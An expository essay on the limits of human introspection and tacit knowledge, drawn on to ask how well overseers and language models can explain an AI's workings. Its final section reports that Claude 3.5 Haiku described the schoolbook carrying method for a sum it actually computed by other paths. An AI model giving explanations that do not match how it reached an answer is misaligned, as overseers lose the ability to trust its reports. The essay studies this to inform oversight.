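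Ten of the 41 participants did not mention any switches during the experiment, but they too identified most of them later. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for pictures they had not chosen. Others kept quiet at first because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made an error. Grassi and colleagues concluded that up to 80% of the participants had noticed switches without reporting them.

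Other experiments suggest that people are reluctant to speak up. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more switches when the experimenter seemed less competent, presumably because it is easier to tell such an experimenter that they have made a mistake. Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, found that adolescents reported only about 10% of switches at the time, but more than half when asked afterwards.

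People who are asked afterwards whether they suspected a trick may believe that they did because they have just heard about it. The evidence that people notice switches without reporting them is also weaker for faces, which Grassi and colleagues used in their second experiment. People later identified only 29% of the face switches they had not reported, compared with 83% for the photographs in the first experiment. Their pupils widened even after switches that they neither reported nor identified. They may have noticed these switches and forgotten them, or their pupils may have responded to something they were never aware of. In the original experiment, people held a physical photograph, so to trust their memory they would have had to suspect a conjuring trick.

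Choice blindness occurs in some conditions but is much less general than the first results suggested. The evidence is mixed on whether people catch more switches when they care about the choice. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of switches. But in their own experiment, participants who were told that correct answers would improve their chances in a prize draw reported no more switches than the rest. The adolescents studied by Sauerland and colleagues also caught switches about equally well whether or not the choice was relevant to them. Relying on people's explanations is also a problem because people can give a reasonable defence of a choice they never made. Some do this knowingly, to be polite or because they think the experimenter wants it.

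### What people know about their own priorities

Nisbett and Wilson knew of one exception to their argument. Earlier researchers had asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how heavily they weighted various facts when diagnosing patients or assessing shares, and had compared the answers with the weights implied by their decisions. The two usually corresponded, but only weakly. Nisbett and Wilson replied that these professionals had learned explicit rules and might be reciting them. They suggested that a stockbroker might describe another stockbroker's decisions as accurately as their own.

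Almost fifty years later, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reported a large test of this kind with ordinary people, analysing data from 1,144 Americans in five studies. In three of the studies, each participant made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. Two of these used imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. After the last choice, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to them.

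To find out how much each attribute had really mattered, Morris and colleagues fitted mathematical models to each person's choices. In the fullest model, the value of an option A is a weighted sum of its attributes:

V(A) = w₁x₁(A) + w₂x₂(A) + … + w₉x₉(A)

Here xᵢ(A) is how option A scores on attribute i, and wᵢ is the weight that the person gives to that attribute, from −1 to 1. Someone who dislikes traffic gives it a negative weight. The person usually chooses the option with the higher value, but not always:

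P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[V(A) − V(B)]))

A large β means the person nearly always picks the higher-value option. The researchers looked for the weights that best fit all 100 choices.

People often use shortcuts instead. They may go by a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute they consider, or notice only which option is better on an attribute, not by how much. Combining these shortcuts gives six possible methods, including the full one. Only 40% of participants used the full method. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, which probably distorted their estimates of self-knowledge. In a test on simulated choosers with preset weights, the fitting procedure recovered those weights almost perfectly.

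The main results were as follows.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Mean correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Mean absolute error in the weights | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Correctly reported the whole method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

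In the studies of homes, about half of the participants had based their choices on a single attribute, which is easy to report. But these participants do not account for the high correlations, which remained high when they were excluded.

The correlation and the error measure different things. Take someone who weighs only three attributes of a home, with fitted weights of 0.8 for size, 0.1 for the kitchen and −0.3 for traffic. They report weights of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. To get the correlation, subtract the average from each set of weights. This leaves 0.6, −0.1 and −0.5 for the fitted weights, and about 0.37, 0.07 and −0.43 for the reported ones. Then multiply the matching pairs, add them up, and divide by the overall spread of the two sets:

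r ≈ 0.43 / √(0.62 × 0.327) ≈ 0.96

The mean absolute error is the average gap between the matching weights:

(|0.8 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.3| + |−0.3 + 0.2|) / 3 ≈ 0.17

A correlation of 0.96 shows that the person knows which attributes matter more, but it does not depend on the absolute size of the weights. If the person had reported exactly half of every true weight, the correlation would have been a perfect 1, while the error would have risen to 0.20.

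Errors of this size can change a decision. Suppose two homes have equal traffic, but one scores 0.3 higher on size and the other scores 1.0 higher on its kitchen. The larger home comes out ahead under the fitted weights (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 versus 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10) but behind under the reported weights (0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 versus 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.30). An agent who relied on this person's stated priorities would sometimes choose the wrong home.

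People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Depending on the study, 35% to 47% correctly reported their whole method, meaning which of the three shortcuts they had and had not used. The chance rate was about 17%.

In the last two studies, Morris and colleagues added the observer control. Each observer watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant, from either the first study of homes or the study of films, and then reported that person's weights and method. The researchers paid observers, but not the original participants, for accuracy. Even so, the average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.17 lower for observers than for participants in the homes study and 0.25 lower in the films study. Observers were also less likely to identify the whole method.

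This comparison is much fairer than the one in the job-applicant study, because the observers had the same choices to study and the researchers scored each person separately instead of averaging over a group. Participants therefore seem to have had information that the observers lacked, but they may not have got it by observing their own thinking. Someone might instead remember years of hating small flats and infer that size must have mattered. Morris and colleagues accept that such inferences could be the whole explanation, but they think it unlikely because participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers were no more accurate about people with backgrounds similar to their own.

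The researchers described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean prediction was 0.44, about half the real figure, and senior academics guessed even lower. The highest guess was 0.80, which only three experts gave. The experts were much better at predicting how many participants would report their whole method correctly, with an average guess of 36%.

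Accuracy varied widely between individuals, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation is noise, since each person's correlation is calculated from only nine weights. People's choice of method, their understanding of the questions and how well the models fitted their choices explained at most about a quarter of the variation. Attention, reasoning ability and people's questionnaire ratings of their own insight did not predict accuracy.

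The setting probably helped the participants, who saw each home described by nine scores and chose between a hundred pairs in one sitting. People rarely choose homes this way in everyday life. Unlabelled influences may be harder to notice, and people may be unwilling to see or admit some of them, such as prejudice when choosing between job candidates. Other researchers have since applied the same method to language models, where they can set the true weight of each attribute by training.

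### Which causes people can report

Morris and colleagues asked about features that people could see, knew to be relevant and were deliberately comparing. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected accurate reports here, because they thought people explain themselves correctly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals. But they did not expect participants to be more accurate than well-informed observers.

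Nisbett and Wilson's theory can accommodate even this, because they accepted that people know things about themselves that observers don't, including what they were paying attention to and what they intended. Someone who decides at the start to choose by size knows about that decision, while an observer has to infer it from a long series of choices. Nisbett and Wilson counted such knowledge as knowledge of the mind's contents rather than its processes. But if the intention did guide the choices, the person has identified one of their causes.

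People also know something about attitudes they may not openly express. Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn's *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* combined 17 studies using the Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting task that many psychologists thought measured unconscious attitudes to social groups. In all 17, participants could predict the pattern of their own results. But people can know they have an attitude without knowing when it affects a decision. An interviewer might know that they favour a certain group and still be wrong about whether this influenced a particular appointment.

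People are worst at identifying causes that seem irrelevant. No shopper thinks of position as a reason for liking stockings. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people were less likely to help a stranger in distress when more bystanders were present. The participants denied that the others had influenced them, however the researchers asked. People who only heard about the experiments also expected the bystanders to make no difference. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people will also overlook the influence of tone of voice, posture and things that didn't happen. For example, someone may feel disliked because a colleague has never been friendly, and then look for a hostile remark to explain the feeling.

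People can even miss a change in their own opinion. George Goethals and Richard Reckman put school students into small discussion groups with others who shared their view on busing to racially integrate schools. An accomplice of the researchers then argued persuasively for the opposite view. Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it. When the researchers asked them to recall their original opinion, and warned that they would check the answers, these students remembered, on average, having opposed busing. No student in the study said that the discussion had changed their mind. Since they did not know their opinions had changed, they could not have traced the change to the accomplice.

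Nisbett and Wilson also suggest why people don't learn from such errors. An insomniac who blames stress can nearly always find some in their life. If they sleep well during their most stressful week ever, they can suppose they were too exhausted to lie awake. On this view, people's confidence in an explanation comes from how plausible it seems, so they can be as sure of a false explanation as of a true one.

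Even for tracing, h, the measure of how well people understand their own model, varies with the type of influence. It is fairly high for features that people openly compare, and an account of an AI that did equally well would tell its overseers roughly what the system was weighing up. But h is close to zero for order, background and unnoticed cues, so an account could meet the human-level standard while missing every such influence on the AI's judgments. Overseers would be unlikely to notice the omission, because people do not think to look for these causes.

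## What people know but cannot explain

The shoppers who denied that position had affected which stockings they chose could at least give another reason for their choice. For many skills, people can't give any explanation. They can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't say how they recognise it. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but can't put into words.

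Tacit knowledge limits how well people can state what they know or break it into parts. How much it limits them depends on whose understanding counts, because an outsider can sometimes state what an expert can't. People also feel sure they could explain things they barely understand. This overconfidence matters for Ruthenis's condition that people be rightly confident in their understanding of an AI's world model.

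### Attending from the parts to the whole

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science, opened *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit knowledge* (2020) calls the line a manifesto and notes that Polanyi admitted its exact meaning was hard to state.

Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, explains why people can't describe some of what they know by looking at how they direct their attention. Someone using a stick for the first time to feel their way in the dark notices it jerking against their palm. With practice, they stop noticing the jerks and feel the objects at the far end. Polanyi calls the sensations in the hand the proximal term and the objects the distal term. People attend from the proximal term to the distal term, relying on the proximal term without focusing on it, so they may be unable to say what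 it contains. In the same way, they attend from the features of a face to the whole face, and usually can't say how they recognise it.

Focusing on the parts of a skill doesn't necessarily help people explain it. They can't directly experience some parts, such as the contractions of the eye muscles that help them judge distance. Other parts stop working when people pay attention to them. A pianist who concentrates on their fingers may be unable to go on playing, and a word repeated over and over loses its meaning. This is a good reason to doubt that people can learn how a skill works by watching themselves use it, but someone else can still study it from the outside, for example by filming the pianist's hands.

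Polanyi also argued that a correct statement of a skill can be useless to the person who needs it. A cyclist who tips to one side stays up by steering into a curve on that side. For a small lean of α radians at speed v, the radius of the curve is roughly

r ≈ v² / (gα)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second, a lean of 0.05 radians (about three degrees) requires a radius of about 51 metres. At twice the speed it requires about 204 metres. Nobody learns to cycle by working this out. Similarly, people who put on spectacles that swap left and right go about helplessly for days, though they know exactly what the spectacles do.

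Polanyi concluded from such cases that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", because people need tacit skill to understand and apply any rule. A learner driver can memorise the manual but still has to learn what its words mean by driving. If Polanyi is right, readers would need a good deal of tacit skill to understand even the fully symbolic world model that Ruthenis hopes for, just as they do to understand a physics textbook.

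### Knowledge left unstated and knowledge that resists statement

The sociologist Harry Collins thought that people used the word "tacit" for things with little in common. His *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) separates knowledge that people merely leave unstated from knowledge that is hard to put into words.

People leave knowledge unstated because they want to keep it secret, assume that everyone has it or don't realise that it matters. In the 1970s Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone. They needed contact with people who had already built one, partly because those people didn't know which details to write down. The builders could have explained many of these details if someone had asked the right questions.

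Knowledge can be hard to put into words because of how human bodies and brains work. Engineers can describe balance in equations and build a machine that follows them, but a human cyclist can't balance that way. Collins thought social knowledge was even harder to make explicit. To cycle in traffic, for example, a person has to know what a driver's glance means at a junction, and the conventions differ between cities and change over time. Collins believed that people could learn them only by living among others who follow them, and that nobody knew how to build a machine that could learn them. Language models have since learned many social conventions from text, but nobody gave them the conventions as a list of rules, so their success hasn't made the knowledge explicit.

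The organisation theorist Haridimos Tsoukas defends a stricter reading of Polanyi. He argues that tacit knowledge has an "essential ineffability", which management writers often overlook by treating it as knowledge that has not yet been put into words. Focusing on the particulars of a skill, he says, does not make the knowledge explicit. Whether a given skill is ineffable or just unstated is partly an empirical question, and psychologists have designed tasks to study it.

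### Learning a pattern without being able to state it

In 1967 Arthur Reber published experiments with artificial grammars, small sets of rules for making strings of letters. One such rule might require a string to start with T, continue with any number of Ps and end with TS, so that TPPTS is allowed but TPPS is not. Reber asked students to memorise strings without telling them there were rules. As they went on, they made fewer errors memorising new strings from the grammar than other students made on random strings. In a further experiment, Reber told students after the memorising stage that the strings had followed rules, and asked them to judge whether new strings followed the same rules. They were right about 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but they could say little about the rules. Reber called this implicit learning.

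Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent found a similar gap in 1984 with a simulated sugar factory. Participants chose how many workers to employ in each period and tried to keep output at 9,000 tons. A hidden equation set the output:

Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁ + e

Here Pₜ is the output in thousands of tons, Wₜ is the workforce in hundreds, Pₜ₋₁ is the previous output and e is randomly −1, 0 or 1. Suppose the last output was 5,000 tons. Ignoring the random term, 700 workers will produce the target of 9,000 tons (14 − 5 = 9). If the manager then keeps the same workforce, which seems sensible, the next output will fall to 5,000 tons (14 − 9 = 5), and output will keep alternating between the two figures. To stay on target, the manager has to increase the workforce to 900.

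Practice made people better at running the factory but no better at answering questions about it. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Instruction did improve control when people also had to talk through their decisions as they made them, which suggests that they could use the explanation, but only with help applying it.

In a 1989 study, William Stanley and colleagues asked people who were practising this kind of task to explain it to an unseen partner, which gave them a better chance to show what they knew than a questionnaire would. Their own performance improved well before their explanations were much use to anyone else. After enough practice, though, novices who received their explanations did better than novices who received none.

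### Whether the learning is unconscious

David Shanks and Mark St. John reviewed such experiments in 1994 and concluded that nobody had satisfactorily demonstrated unconscious learning. They argued that a test of awareness must cover the information people actually used and be sensitive enough to detect everything relevant that those people consciously know.

Reber's questions fail the first requirement if the students never learned the grammar. They could have remembered pairs and triples of letters and accepted any new string that looked familiar. In 1990 Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau found that people trained only on letter pairs sorted new strings nearly as well as people who had studied whole strings. Participants could also recognise the pairs, so they were conscious of much of the information they were using. The sugar factory may be a similar case. Zoltan Dienes and Richard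 Fahey found in 1995 that people controlled it best in situations they had already handled correctly. They may have been relying on memories of those situations, in which case they had no equation to report.

Later experiments have also had trouble meeting the second requirement. People find a target on a cluttered screen faster when the layout repeats, and researchers have often reported that participants did not recognise the layout. In 2016 Miguel Vadillo, Emmanouil Konstantinidis and Shanks reviewed 73 studies of this effect, with 181 tests of awareness. Most of the tests found no reliable sign of awareness, but the pooled results showed that participants recognised the layouts slightly better than chance. The samples in single studies had often been too small to detect this.

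Dienes and other defenders of implicit learning instead ask people how confident they are in each answer, and find that people often beat chance on strings they say they are guessing about. This isn't decisive either, because a cautious person may say "guess" when they have a slight hunch. In 2005 Dienes and Ryan Scott distinguished knowing that a string is grammatical from knowing the structure that makes it so. People can be conscious of the first without being conscious of the second, just as native speakers often know that a sentence is grammatical but can't explain why.

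The critics have the stronger argument about Reber's original evidence, but the human-level standard doesn't depend on who is right. Even if every student was aware of some letter pairs, none of them could have written out the grammar. The grammar describes how the experimenter made the strings, but the students may have remembered them in a quite different form, so someone who looked for the grammar in their memories might not have found it.

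### A minute of instruction in chick sexing

Egg producers want male and female chicks separated within hours of hatching, and the professional chick sexers who do this have become a standard example of unexplained expertise. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), chick sexers report that in many cases they have no idea how they decide, and that they look at the chick's rear end and see that it is male or female.

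In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to find out what chick sexers see. Biederman had looked on and off for nearly twenty years at 18 published pictures of chicks' genitals without finding a difference between the sexes. Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, circled the important area in each picture, a pinhead-sized bump that sexers call the bead. Once the researchers knew where to look, they saw that the bead was rounded in males and flat or pointed in females. They sketched the difference, and Carlson confirmed it.

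They then had 36 students and academics with no experience of chick sexing sort the pictures. One group spent about a minute reading a single page of instructions on finding the bead and judging its shape, then sorted the same pictures again in a new order. Five professionals also sorted the pictures. The original photographer had chosen many rare and difficult types, so the researchers also estimated how each group would do if each type appeared as often as it does in commercial flocks.

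| Group | Correct on the 18 pictures | Estimated for a normal mix of chicks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Instructed novices | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Practice doesn't explain the improvement. The accuracy of sixteen novices who took the test twice without instructions fell from 59.0% to 54.1%. The instructed novices also started to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between their accuracy and the professionals' rose from 0.21 before the instructions to 0.82 after them.

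The novices had not become better sexers than the professionals. The professionals reported about 99% accuracy on live chicks, at almost 1,000 birds an hour, and they could press on an ambiguous bead to bring out its shape, which they could not do with pictures. The comparison is also weakened because the instructed and uninstructed novices came from different universities, and because the researchers worked out the rule on the same pictures they used in the test. The rule also leaves out part of the skill. Sexers said they typically reached 95% accuracy in two or three months but needed years to learn all the rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suspected that sexers recognise rare types by remembering similar birds.

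Still, the result counts against one of Polanyi's claims. Polanyi thought that what students learn when they practise identifying diseases, rocks and animals "cannot be put into words, nor even conveyed by pictures". Biederman and Shiffrar conveyed a large part of such a skill with one page of words and pictures. None of the professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram like this in training. Some did describe males as "round" and females as "pointy", so they could already put part of the rule into words, but it took an outsider to turn it into something a novice could use.

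An expert's failure to explain a skill is therefore weak evidence that nobody can explain it. The same applies to the objection that people can't say how they type, see or speak. Even when someone else finds a rule that works, the expert may not be using it. The correlation of 0.82 suggests that sexers use the shape of the bead, but they said they matched each bird to a type, and a novice following a rule could make similar errors for different reasons.

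### Extracting rules from experts

Computer scientists met the same difficulty on a larger scale in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built expert systems. These programs gave advice by applying hundreds of rules from human specialists. An engineer would interview a specialist, write down rules, run them on real cases and go back to the specialist with the mistakes. The specialist would think of an exception, and the engineer would add it and try again. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, called this work the field's bottleneck.

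Questioning experts to turn their knowledge into rules sometimes succeeded. MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics. In a 1979 evaluation, eight specialists judged recommendations for ten patients with meningitis without knowing which came from the program. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 62.5% for the best of the human doctors. Physicians could evidently state much of what they knew when somebody questioned them patiently, case by case.

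Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that a program built from an expert's rules performs like a competent beginner. In their view, beginners follow rules, while experts respond to a situation's resemblance to thousands of earlier ones. An expert who has to supply rules therefore falls back on what they learned as a beginner.

Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky's 1980 study of soybean diseases supports half of this argument. They compared rules they had drawn from an expert with rules a program derived from 290 descriptions of diseased plants. On 340 other plants, the expert's rules ranked the correct disease first in 71.8% of cases and the program's rules in 97.6%. The expert's statements therefore left out much that was useful, but the program's rules were also readable, which means the missing knowledge could be stated. Experts still had to help choose which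 features of a plant to record, much as Carlson had to show Biederman and Shiffrar where to look.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Chick sexers know that they can't explain their decisions, but in other areas people think they have an explanation until somebody asks for it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. For four of the items, they then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's account, rating their understanding again along the way.

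In the first studies, people's average rating of their own understanding fell from about 4 to about 3 after they tried to explain the items and answer the question. Their ratings rose again when they read the expert's account and rated what they now knew, so the drop was not simply a loss of confidence. The overestimate was smaller for facts such as capital cities, for the plots of films and for procedures such as cooking pasta. People have usually had to recall a capital or cook a meal, so they have some evidence of whether they can, but they seldom have to explain how a zip works.

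Some of the fall may come from people misunderstanding the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that a person who asks how a wireless speaker works is generally asking how to connect it, not about radio waves. People may rate how well they can operate a device when the researcher means how well they know its mechanism. In line with this, *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) found that people's first ratings were more accurate when the instructions told them to consider the mechanism.

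Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reported that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* examined this in six preregistered experiments, where trying to explain a zip, for example, might make someone less sure how snow forms. A lower rating in Rozenblit and Keil's method may therefore reflect general humility, and does not prove that the person has found a particular gap.

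Rebecca Lawson, in *The science of cycology* (2006), avoided this problem by testing what people knew. She gave 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled, an incomplete sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. In their drawings, 44% made at least one mistake that would stop a bicycle from working properly. The most common was to run the chain around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Poor drawing was not the main reason, because 40% also made a mistake when they only had to choose the correct picture from four.

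Lawson then told 94 more people to think about what the pedals and chain do and how a cyclist steers. The hint didn't help, and 60% of them made a mistake in the drawing, though differences in who took part largely explain the higher figure. Only 9% of 68 cycling enthusiasts made a mistake. Nearly everyone in the studies who seldom cycled had learned how to, so most of the people who drew unworkable bicycles had ridden a real one without gaining reliable knowledge of how it works.

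In the first group, people rated their knowledge of bicycles at 4.6 out of 7 before the task and 4.5 after it. The correlation between the first rating and the number of errors was −0.43. People who rated their knowledge higher tended to make fewer errors, but the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in errors (0.43² ≈ 0.18).

Training may not remove the illusion of understanding. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists can have a sense of understanding without actually understanding. Keil (2012), in *Feasibility of Folk Science*, similarly writes that even the most sophisticated adults rely on informal "folk science". One suspected cause of the illusion is easy access to answers. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could get from a search engine or an AI. This is a problem for Ruthenis's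 idea that people could use a vast world model as they use Wikipedia, by looking up the part they need, because they might come to believe that they understood all of it.

### Two people who are equally accurate

Researchers have to compare a person's confidence with their accuracy over many answers to tell whether the confidence is justified. A weather forecaster, for example, is well calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days for which they gave a 60% chance of rain.

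A person's confidence can be well calibrated without indicating which of their answers are right. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe a person who answers 60% of questions correctly, and who is 90% confident in every correct answer and 80% confident in every wrong one. Their average confidence is 86%, far above their accuracy, but it is always higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Someone who also gets 60% right but is 60% confident every time is perfectly calibrated, yet their confidence gives no clue to which answers are wrong.

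A common measure, the Brier score, combines both qualities. It is the average of (f − c)², where f is the confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better:

Overconfident person: 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.262

Person who always says 60%: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.240

The second person scores slightly better, but the first would be more useful to anyone who learned to discard the 80% answers.

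There is a further difficulty, which is that people find it easier to tell their right answers from their wrong ones when the task is easy. Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, introduced a measure that takes this into account. It starts from d′, a standard measure of how well someone can tell two things apart:

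d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If a sexer says "male" for 84% of males and 16% of females, d′ is 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 2. The new measure, meta-d′, is the d′ that a person with perfect awareness of their own evidence would need to produce the same pattern of confidence. The ratio meta-d′/d′ measures efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that people use all the evidence behind their answers when they judge how sure to be, while 0.7 means that they lose about 30% of it.

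*Contested science* (Said, Fischer and Anders, 2021) gives the example of two people who both have a d′ of 2, but one has a meta-d′ of 1.9 and the other 1.2. Suppose each answers 1,000 two-choice questions without favouring either option, and feels sure of 500 of their correct answers. The theory then predicts roughly the following.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2 | 2 |
| meta-d′ | 1.9 | 1.2 |
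| meta-d′/d′ | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Correct answers | 840 | 840 |
| Sure and right | 500 | 500 |
| Sure and wrong | 26 | 49 |
| Share of sure answers that are wrong | 5% | 9% |

An employer who looked only at accuracy would think them equally good. If the employer acted only on confident answers, B would cause almost twice as many mistakes.

The ratio is better for comparing methods than for certifying individuals. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on six large datasets. All of them fell, as they should, when Rahnev artificially made people's confidence less informative, but most had poor test-retest reliability, so a person who scores well on one day may not score well on another.

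### Being rightly confident about an AI's world model

The chick sexers show that someone can be rightly confident without an explanation. They settled doubtful cases by cutting the chick open. One hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each error, so its sexers had a strong reason to learn how often they were wrong. Overseers with similar feedback could be rightly confident in their use of an AI's concepts even if they couldn't put those concepts into words. Whether such intuitions deserve trust depends on the conditions in which people acquired them.

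People can be confident using a model without being able to explain it. An engineer who gets good answers by running a model may understand its mechanism no better than Lawson's participants understood the bicycle chain. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure could serve as a first check. Before rating their understanding of part of the model, engineers could write out how it works and predict what it will do in a case they haven't seen.

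Ruthenis's condition also doesn't specify how finely people's confidence has to track their accuracy. A team might be 90% sure of its account of each part of the model and be right about 90% of the parts. It would be well calibrated, but it wouldn't know which tenth to avoid relying on. For safety, the team must be less confident where its account is wrong. Meta-d′ comes closer to measuring this, but scoring it would take many questions about the model with independently known answers. Human self-understanding doesn't set a fixed standard here, since people's confidence is fairly informative for some tasks but a poor guide to how well they can explain how a bicycle works.

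## How accurately language models explain themselves

An engineer who wants to know why an AI made a judgment can ask it. Language models explain their answers fluently, but they learned from text in which people explain themselves, so they can produce a plausible reason without any information about their own workings. Overseers need a faithful explanation, one that matches the process that produced the behaviour. Researchers can test faithfulness more directly in models than in people, because they can install a cause through training, or change a model's internal state and see whether its explanation changes too.

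### Preferences that researchers installed

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) is the closest parallel to the study in which Morris and colleagues asked people how they had chosen homes and films. The researchers trained two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on the choices of 100 invented characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. Each type of choice had five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each one, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training data included 50 choices by each character but not the weights.

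The researchers then gave the models new choices and estimated the weights that best explained what they chose. The estimated weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine choosing as each character and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models could not infer the weights by rereading their choices, because these conversations did not include any choices.

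The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights that the trained models used.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, not trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

To train the models in self-report, the researchers showed them the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The training also made the models better at reporting preferences that nobody had installed.

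Morris and colleagues found average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 when people chose homes, but this does not show that people know themselves better than the models do. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person and averaged the results, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled 500 weights from 100 types of choice. The two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose a model's true weights are 80, 60 and 40 for one type of choice and −40, −60 and −80 for another. It reports 40, 60 and 80 for the first and −80, −60 and −40 for the second. It has the order exactly backwards each time, so the correlation within each type is −1. Pooled, the correlation is

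r = 20,000 / 23,200 ≈ 0.86

because the model correctly reports which type has the positive weights. The preferences also differ. People had often held theirs for years, and could partly guess them from memory, while the models had just acquired random ones. The models also had ten attempts at each report, which the researchers averaged.

The original models' scores show that common sense was not enough to guess the weights. But those models had not seen the characters' choices, so the comparison doesn't test what a well-informed outsider could infer. A statistician with Macbeth's 50 choices could also estimate his weights, perhaps more accurately than GPT-4o reported them. The experiment shows that a model can state something it learned only from examples, but not that it has privileged access to its own workings. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting.

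### A schoolbook explanation of addition

Like the people who chose homes and films, a language model can be wrong about how it reached an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces the computation that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates that the total is near 92. Another works out that the last digit is 5, using a component that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together, the two paths give 95.

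When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. This is a valid way to add, but it does not match the computation that the researchers found. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but learned to do them separately, without those explanations as a guide. Like the students who said they had named Tide because it was the best-known detergent, the model gave the explanation that anyone would expect.

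This is a single example, and the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts. But the researchers tested part of their account by replacing one component with another. The component for 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation. When they swapped in the component for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the component controls the last digit.

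### Concept injection

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, worked in the other direction, by putting a known concept into a model and asking whether it could detect it. A language model processes text in layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to talk about a word such as "bread", recorded their activations, and subtracted their average activations for other words. The difference, v, represents the concept of bread. Lindsey then added it to the activations h at one layer while the model was answering an unrelated question:

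h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the injection's strength. The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. An answer counted as successful only if it was coherent, reported an injection and named the right concept. The model also had to report the injection before writing the concept's name, since a model that had already written "bread" for no apparent reason could infer the injection from its own words.

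Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. If researchers injected a concept half the time and the model reported an injection only when it succeeded, a report would be very strong evidence of an injection. Without a report, the chance of an injection would fall only from 50% to 44% (0.4 / 0.9).

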